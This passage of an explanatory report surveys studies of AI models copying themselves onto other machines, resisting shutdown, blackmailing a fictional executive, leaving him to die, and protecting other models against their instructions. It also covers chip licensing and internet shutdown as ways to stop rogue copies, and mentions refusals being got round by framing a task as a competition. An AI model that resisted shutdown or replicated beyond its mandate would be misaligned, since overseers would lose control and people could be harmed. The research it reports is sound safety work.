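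Shutting down the internet would leave the copies running but make it harder for them to spread and coordinate. One method targets the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for traffic. If all the main backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically restore the routes.

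Another method targets the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier to arrange. But many other servers keep local copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need the names.

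Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some could still travel over private links and satellites.

Any effective internet shutdown would also disrupt payments, industrial control systems, public safety and military operations. In the removal model, a shutdown lowers *b*, but it probably lowers *d* too, because people would have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet.

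Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, which would lower *b*. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies and delete them, which would raise *d*. Both would have to break into other people's computers, and both might damage the systems they were meant to save or escape control themselves. A hunter that people could reliably restrain might be too constrained to beat an AI without such limits. Its important advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue copies would have to find hardware wherever they could. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built one for this purpose, and he can't say whether it would win.

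Vermeer looked only at fast, unilateral, global measures, so the study doesn't show that a worldwide population would be unstoppable. It left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network. A dozen governments working from a prepared plan might achieve more with less damage, and one of Vermeer's main conclusions is that governments should do this planning before a crisis. They would also need to work out who or what was behind an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants acted as the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

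### Chips that need a licence to run

Governments could also prepare the hardware in advance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes one way to do this. Each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checks for a valid licence key and up-to-date firmware, the chip's built-in control software. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, and if it expired, the module would stop the chip from working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this offline licensing.

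The main advantage is that the authority can stop a chip without reaching it, by withholding the next key. Disconnecting the chip from the internet therefore doesn't help a rogue copy for long. The drawback is that a chip with a 30-day licence can keep working for up to 30 days after the authority decides to stop it.

A licence also applies to a chip, not to the model running on it. To stop a rogue copy that has hijacked a company's server, the authority has to know which server it is on, and withholding the key also harms the company. If nobody knows where the copies are, the authority could let every licence lapse. This would stop legitimate AI services as well as the rogue copies, but it would do far less damage than an electromagnetic pulse.

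Existing security modules aren't strong enough for this job because, according to CNAS, commercial versions generally can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. CNAS recommends making chips tamper-evident first, so that an inspector can see if someone has interfered with them, and eventually tamper-proof. It estimated that leading firms could do the work in 18 months to four years. The scheme would also need a record of who owns each chip and some physical inspections.

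These requirements come mainly from export control, where the chip's owner is the one suspected of cheating. A rogue copy on a hijacked server can't physically open the casing, so it would have to find a flaw in the firmware, steal or forge licence keys, or persuade a person to help. Protecting the keys may therefore matter more against rogue AI than protecting the casing.

Chips already sold are the largest gap. They have only some of the necessary components. CNAS suggests that a firmware update could add an early form of licensing to exported chips, but an owner who wants to avoid control has reason not to install it. Even if all new chips required a licence, the old ones would keep working for years. CNAS would apply the scheme primarily to data-centre chips, so copies of small models could also move to gaming cards.

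By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring companies to track chips, but not to license them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Chip Security Act, which would make manufacturers track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion to the government. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed on December 3 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

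Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

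In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the bill's requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the account. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also calls the industry's position circular, because the industry demands validation at global scale before any requirement takes effect but opposes the deployment that would provide it. Reuters had reported earlier that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips.

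Nvidia's recent actions weaken the claim that tracking can't work. On November 30 it announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. But the customers running it agreed to do so, and a smuggler would not, so this is only partial evidence that tracking would work against people who resist it.

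Location checks alone would do little against rogue copies. They could help investigators match a suspicious chip to a building, but the Chip Security Act would give nobody the power to disable the chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the bill excludes consumer hardware and leaves stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. That bill would be the closest Congress has come to the CNAS proposal, but its supporters would still have to decide what to do about the chips already in use.

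### Why nobody can recall published weights

Regulators have turned to chips partly because nobody can delete or disable every copy of an open model's weights. The downloaded files run without contacting the developer, and they don't expire. A court could order known holders to delete their copies, but one file on a disconnected drive would be enough to start the model again. A stored file uses no accelerator and sends no traffic, so investigators have almost nothing to detect. In the removal model, *d* applies only to running instances, so a stored copy could still be started after their number reaches zero.

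The developer can't repair the model either. When a company fixes a hosted model, every user gets the new version, but anyone can keep using the flawed version of an open-weight model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* explains that people can also strip out a model's safety training with further fine-tuning. The paper's experiments didn't require this. The open-weight models tested often refused to attack a computer, but the refusals were inconsistent, and people could get around them by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

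Publishing a model's weights can also make replication easier. Most of the successful agents in those experiments copied the weights from the machine they were running on, but some downloaded them from the public site Hugging Face. A limit on data leaving the first machine would not have stopped those downloads. Removing the model from Hugging Face would block that route, but it would not stop agents from using mirrors or private copies.

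An open-weight model is not necessarily out of control as soon as its developer publishes it, because users can switch off their own instances and the largest models still need expensive hardware. A developer that is unsure about a model's dangers can withhold the weights and publish them later, but it can't undo publication. It also has to consider future hardware, because a model that needs a data centre this year may run on much cheaper machines in a few years.

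## Experiments in which models copy themselves

A population of rogue copies can grow only if each copy can make others and does so. A model that knows how to install itself on another machine may never do it unless asked, and one that tries unasked may lack the skill to succeed. In most experiments, researchers measure ability by telling an agent to copy itself and counting how often it succeeds.

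The definition of a copy also varies. In the strictest tests, the agent has to transfer the model's weights, the software that runs them and the harness, the program that turns the model's text into actions. The essay *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that copy only their prompt and files, which avoids moving the very large weight files. If these agents call a hosted model, its owner can still cut them off.

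### The Fudan tests and RepliBench

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents built on two open-weight models to clone themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working copy in five of its ten trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in nine of its ten.

The team's larger 2025 study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models. Each agent received login details for obtaining a container, an isolated compartment that behaves like a separate computer, and a short instruction to replicate itself there, but no procedure. It had to transfer its own files, install missing software, including necessary packages the researchers had deliberately left off the installation list, and start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded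 when the new copy answered requests, and 11 of the 32 managed this at least once in ten trials. One model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in seven trials, and one with 14 billion, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in three.

Google and OpenAI had found that their models could complete only a few of the steps needed to copy themselves. The Fudan researchers suggest that the companies' agent software didn't bring out the models' full ability. They may be right, but Fudan's own task was close to an ordinary installation job. The agent already had the password, both containers were on the same physical server, and the new container had an accelerator and no defenders.

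The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues for checking early whether models can replicate autonomously, because such replication may be especially difficult to reverse. *RepliBench*, by AISI researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. In 2025 the researchers tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions.

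That scoring is generous, because a model gets ten attempts at each task and passes if any of them works. A model that succeeded in 7 per cent of single attempts would score above 50 per cent. Ten attempts are reasonable for a task like writing a program, which an agent can retry in private, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert somebody. The models could rent cloud machines and steal weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require of customers, and to set up agents that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replicating at the time.

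*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites AISI's December 2025 report, in which measured ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. But RepliBench scores the component skills separately, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can perform them all in sequence.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

Palisade Research, a Berkeley safety group, published that paper in May 2026. Its agents had to break into the second machine before copying anything. The target ran a web application with one deliberate flaw. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent which machine to attack and what to do there, but not what the flaw was or how to use it. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests, even if it never attacked anything itself.

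The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT are hosted models and couldn't copy theirs, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose files total about 119 GB.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
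| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The samples are small, so the success rates are uncertain. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 65 to 90 per cent. For GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 12 of 36, the interval is about 20 to 50 per cent. Excluding refusals also makes Qwen3.6-27B, with 16 of 48, appear to match GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and produced a copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs, compared with 27 per cent for the Qwen model. Excluding refusals makes sense if the person giving the orders can keep rewording them until the model complies.

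Newer Claude models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the software in 26, but only six of those copies answered. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs, and 29 copies answered. The older models failed at long file transfers and fiddly installations, which are ordinary engineering work. Developers want their models to do this work well for paying customers, so they can't easily hold the skill back.

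Palisade then tested whether a copy could make the next copy. In the first version, the researchers saved a machine that an agent had taken over and started new runs from it. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs at the second step. At the third step, it refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in six of the remaining 94.

In the second version, which needed no restarts, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Each machine had a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes and produced three new copies, the last of which was working when the researchers stopped it.

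One chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If every step succeeded a third of the time, as the model's first step did in the main test, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 tries. But a real copy could try again after a failure or switch to a different machine.

### What the targets leave out

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist not involved in the study, compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even medium monitoring. Palisade concedes much of this in the paper. The targets had no intrusion detection, didn't limit repeated attempts, and stored login details where an intruder could get them, which real web applications rarely do. Every target also had suitable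 accelerators.

Palisade answers that hacking ability is improving independently, and that the study's main contribution is the copying that follows a successful break-in. This describes the results fairly. A statement by Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is harder to defend. He said the world is rapidly nearing a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, but no agent in the study had to search the internet for a machine with the right chips or survive an attempt to remove it.

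O'Reilly also argues that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every new machine would be absurdly conspicuous. This objection holds for an office network but is weaker in a data centre that moves model files every day. It also weakens as models shrink, and Qwen3.6-27B is already about half that size.

Opus 4.6's 81 per cent is its success rate at copying Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model, and not the chance that Claude could escape. Claude never had its own weights to copy. To copy itself, it would first have to get them past its owner's security and then find much more hardware than Qwen needs. If the chain in the experiment continued, Qwen would have to make the next copy, and its success rate on the first target was 19 per cent.

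Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers the trend the most important finding. Within a year, Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent and GPT's from 0 to 33. The trend is better evidence than any single rate because each model faced the same easy target. But Claude's rate can't rise much further on this test, and success rates may be much lower against a defended target.

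### Larger networks and cheaper machines

Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge soon tested a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, on a bigger network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built the worm around an open-weight model that fits on one accelerator. They released it on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices with common security flaws. On average, over 15 seven-day runs, it took control of 23 machines and installed itself on 20. Copies made further copies for an average of five generations and a maximum of seven.

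A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. This worm devised an attack for each machine and revised the attack if it failed. It also exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, using published warnings about them.

Of the 20 machines, those with a suitable accelerator ran their own copies of the weights, while the others ran only the agent program and sent their queries to the stronger machines. This lets the worm use far more machines than Palisade's agents could. It also makes the worm more vulnerable, because if defenders cleaned every machine with an accelerator, the others would have no model to call.

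The worm had more help than Palisade's agents did. Guan and colleagues wrote a specialised harness that supplied the technical knowledge a small model lacks. Clark, summarising what appears to be the same study, notes that the agent had ready-made tools for the copying step. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would last on a network where people were looking for it.

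In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether an AI worm could run without powerful chips, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A model with 9 billion parameters set up the software needed to run itself on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from small developer boards to a Google AI chip. The researchers also linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens a second.

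The test of the full sequence used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* explains that the devices had no password protection, so this was a best case for the worm. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on each one. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

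The only model that could do the task was too large to fit on the devices. Anthropic forecasts that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could be capable enough by the end of 2026. It bases this on how fast general capability scores have been rising, which may not be a good guide to success at this task. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

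Even a capable small model would be slow on such hardware. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that the 9-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on the TV boxes, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. The article also gives an estimate that a network of two million hijacked devices, about the size of the real botnet Kimwolf, would have roughly the computing capacity of 40 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, or five ordinary eight-chip machines.

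Even slow growth might outpace removal. According to Scripps News, Anthropic expects infections to double over days, not minutes. In the removal model, a population that would otherwise double every week shrinks only if people remove more than 9 per cent of the copies each day. Mandiant's data on human intruders suggested a daily removal rate of about 5 per cent. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off that helps the defenders, since a worm that spreads faster also sends more multi-gigabyte files and is easier to notice. But noticing an infected device doesn't repair it, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Scripps News that owners of many cheap devices can't patch them and have to throw them away.

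Copies may also learn from one another without any change to their weights. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents inherited earlier agents' notes, and the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Later copies keep what they have already read even if the copy that wrote it is removed.

### Copying without being told to

The agents in these experiments had all been told to copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models would replicate without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and had permission to start more instances of itself. In one scenario, heavy traffic overloaded the service and the agent had to get it running normally again. The researchers counted the trials in which the agent started more instances than the task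 required. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added instances in every trial, but Qwen2.5-72B exceeded the required number in all ten of its trials and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

In another scenario, an automatic process kept shutting instances down while the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 started too many instances in nine of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none, the reverse of their earlier ranking. Whether a model does this therefore depends partly on the scenario.

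Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half the models show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. This seems too strong, because a human administrator would also start more instances in both scenarios, and the second set of instructions required uninterrupted service. Running too many instances on a cluster the agent is allowed to manage is wasteful, but it is very different from copying model weights to a stranger's computer.

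A variation on the traffic scenario is more informative because it tested whether the agents would obey a rule. When the researchers forbade them to use the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini started new instances in two of ten trials, down from nine without the ban. When the researchers added that failure would lead to its shutdown, the number rose to three. One extra trial is too few to support the paper's suggestion that a threat to survival makes models disregard constraints. The paper's results also show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only Claude model to obey the ban perfectly, although the paper credits the Claude models in general with doing so. Claude Sonnet 4 still started instances in every trial.

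Other evidence is mixed. The Fudan researchers report successful runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being asked. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by December 2025. Palisade's paper cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The tendency seems to appear only in particular situations, so tests that don't include them may miss it.

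A worm doesn't need any such tendency if a person tells it to copy itself. Palisade treats deliberate release as a separate threat that faces fewer obstacles than an AI acting on its own. The person would need to give the instruction only once, because each copy in the four-machine chain passed the original prompt to the next.

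## Experiments on whether models accept being shut down

An agent in the middle of a task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it doesn't value survival, because a stopped agent can't finish. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, Guive quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if anyone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes a step in fetching the coffee.

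This argument assumes that the agent places no value on obedience itself. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent and stopping early is worth 0. Someone will press the shutdown button with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone, and with a lower probability *f* if the agent interferes. Interfering then raises the expected value from 1 − *g* to 1 − *f*. But if the agent also subtracts *c* for disobeying, interfering has the higher expected value only when *g* − *f* is greater than *c*.

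In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual versions of the argument need more support at this point. An AI system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may count against staying on. Thorstad also examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley, in which an agent that expects a better outcome if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, which amounts to setting *c* to zero. Developers train models to follow instructions, so *c* is probably above zero for real models. Experiments can give some idea of how large it is.

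### Palisade's shutdown tests

In July 2025 Palisade Research gave models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down, and the researchers counted how often each model prevented the shutdown to finish the set.

When the instructions did not mention shutdown, OpenAI's o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs. Nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown, so this result doesn't show disobedience. The researchers then ran the test another 100 times per model with the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all OpenAI reasoning models, still resisted in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction, while Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted with or without it.

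Some readers objected that the instructions contradicted each other, because a model can't both finish the problems and let someone shut it down. Palisade Research therefore told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47 per cent of 200 runs. Moving the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made resistance more common, even though OpenAI trains its models to give that prompt priority. Warning the model that it would never run again also increased resistance, but the researchers doubt that this result means much, because the models probably recognised the warning as fiction.

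Palisade later extended the test to 13 models, and Thorstad reports the results. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced its rate to 67 per cent. Adding that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 per cent.

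Thorstad notes that the task was harmless and thinks the results for the 12 models other than Grok 4 could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs that included an instruction to allow shutdown. But without that instruction, three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time, and people who deploy agents won't always think to include it.

### Were the instructions unclear?

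In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. In their version, asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown, and a run counted as compliant only if the model asked immediately. This measure is stricter than Palisade's, because a model that looked around first and then complied would fail.

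| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task, so keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Gemini's reasoning suggests why the wording mattered so much. Its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance notice and 89 per cent of those with it. In the comments below the post, a co-author compares the set-up to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game.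 A player might reasonably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test provides little evidence of a wish to survive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. They also don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which could matter for a model that people run millions of times.

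Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and agreed that a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. They added that a nearly identical instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that someone who searches hard enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, whereas they had found the resistance on about their second attempt.

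So the two teams disagree less about the cause than about how reassuring the clearer wording is. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the danger is much the same whether a model has a standing wish to survive or concludes anew in each task that staying on is useful. One of the post's authors replied that people can control the second kind of motive by stating in the prompt that shutdown comes first. The results for this task support that reply, because a sufficiently clear instruction reduced resistance to zero or nearly zero in every model. But someone has to anticipate the conflict and write the instruction before the agent starts work.

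### The threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 experiments gave models a stronger reason to resist. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the software developer Simon Willison describes how the company put 16 models in charge of a fictional firm's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often each model tried to blackmail the executive. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room, and the model could prevent its replacement by leaving the executive to die.

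| Model | Blackmail | Left the executive to die |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

DeepSeek-R1's blackmail rate of 79 per cent, which Fortune (2025) called the lowest, was the lowest only among the models in Anthropic's headline chart. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail* gives lower rates for three models that Anthropic tested in adapted versions of the scenario: 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never left the executive to die.

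Claude Opus 4 never resisted shutdown in Palisade's test but had the joint highest blackmail rate here, while o3 resisted 79 per cent of the time in Palisade's test and blackmailed 9 per cent of the time here. The two tests therefore don't seem to measure a single tendency to resist shutdown.

Anthropic acknowledged designing the scenarios so that a model could achieve its goals only through harmful action. When ethical options were available, the models tended to choose them. The emails also placed the affair right next to the news of the replacement, which may have suggested to the model that it was supposed to use both. Anthropic knew of no model taking such harmful action in real use at the time. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, which is hard to explain if it was only playing along with a test.

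The role of the model's assigned goal is also disputed. In one variation, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same priorities. The Decoder reports that many still chose blackmail, often citing distrust of the replacement. But *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a March 2026 Google DeepMind finding that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the goal's importance. Businesses' own prompts almost never stress it. Differences between the models or the scenarios might explain the two companies' conflicting results.

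Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, which the company credits partly to changes in training. A score of zero is difficult to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Willison quotes the document Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to report full results because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suppressed the internal traces of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Evaluation awareness therefore accounted for some of the good behaviour, but 7 per cent is still far below the 96 per cent of Opus 4.

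Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in models available by summer 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to comply gracefully with a shutdown, but it preserved its memory files and concealed this. The researchers found this single case by searching for failures, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

In a related test, an agent had objected to a training run that would change another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, although many intervened without permission and told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model.

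### Models that protect other models

An agent that prevents its own shutdown may only be trying to finish its work, but that can't explain why an agent would protect another model when doing so means failing at its own task. Researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz created such a situation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026).

Researchers placed an agent at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and gave it routine work that would lead to another agent's shutdown if done properly, without telling it to protect anything. In one scenario, it had to grade the other agent's answers under a policy of shutting down any agent that scored below a threshold. In another, it had to clear files from a server that held the other agent's weights. It also had a record of past cooperation games with the other agent, which included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

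All seven models in the first version of the study protected the other agent in some runs, as did Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers added later. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro saved a partner's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. The models protected even untrustworthy partners to some degree. They also treated their own shutdown differently when a partner was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials on average with a partner and 1 per cent without.

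As with Anthropic's scenarios, critics said that the set-up had shaped the result and that the models may have recognised a simulation. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* quotes Potter's reply that the researchers "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The alternative explanations the researchers list include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned from safety training.

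Some details of the design make the objection plausible. The cooperation record was irrelevant to the work, so including it hinted that the relationship mattered. The standard prompt also told the agent that it didn't need permission to complete its task, which may have encouraged it to take initiative. An agent that saves a huge file before someone wipes a server may simply be doing what a careful administrator would do.

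The same team designed controls for these problems in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. They used real company names, removed the encouraging language and stated that the files were no longer needed. They also replaced the weights with a customer database to check whether agents would save any valuable file. The paper's full title describes the models as acting "in defiance of user instructions". The team also ran two agents in commercial agent software on real servers, with 400 runs across the two. Agents still noticed in 16 instances that the supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

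An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the original models and found the same general pattern, in which models gave more protection to partners they trusted more. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged software, possibly because Google had altered the hosted model. The 99.7 per cent figure may therefore no longer describe the model people use.

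The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. Loyalty among AIs is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a general reluctance to harm a colleague fits the result better. Either motive would be a problem for an owner who relies on one agent to evaluate or switch off another. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a partner, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

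### Telling a model that it will be deleted

In all these experiments the threat was fictional, and a model that recognises this has no reason to act on it. Guive, drawing on an earlier post by Matthew Barnett, proposes making the threat real. Developers would train a model, tell it truthfully that they will soon delete its weights, and then delete them unless it escapes or negotiates.

The test is meant to detect scheming, in which a model manipulates its own training so it can later gain power and pursue goals its developers didn't intend. In an ordinary test, a schemer can behave well and wait. A schemer facing deletion gains nothing by waiting, so it would have to try to escape or confess in exchange for some reward.

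Guive gives a 10 per cent chance that the next large increase in model size produces a schemer. A schemer would have a 55 per cent chance of attempting escape, and a harmless model a 5 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, an escape attempt would raise the chance that the model is a schemer from 10 per cent to 0.055/(0.055 + 0.045), or 55 per cent. No escape attempt would be weaker evidence, raising the chance that the model is harmless from 90 to 95 per cent.

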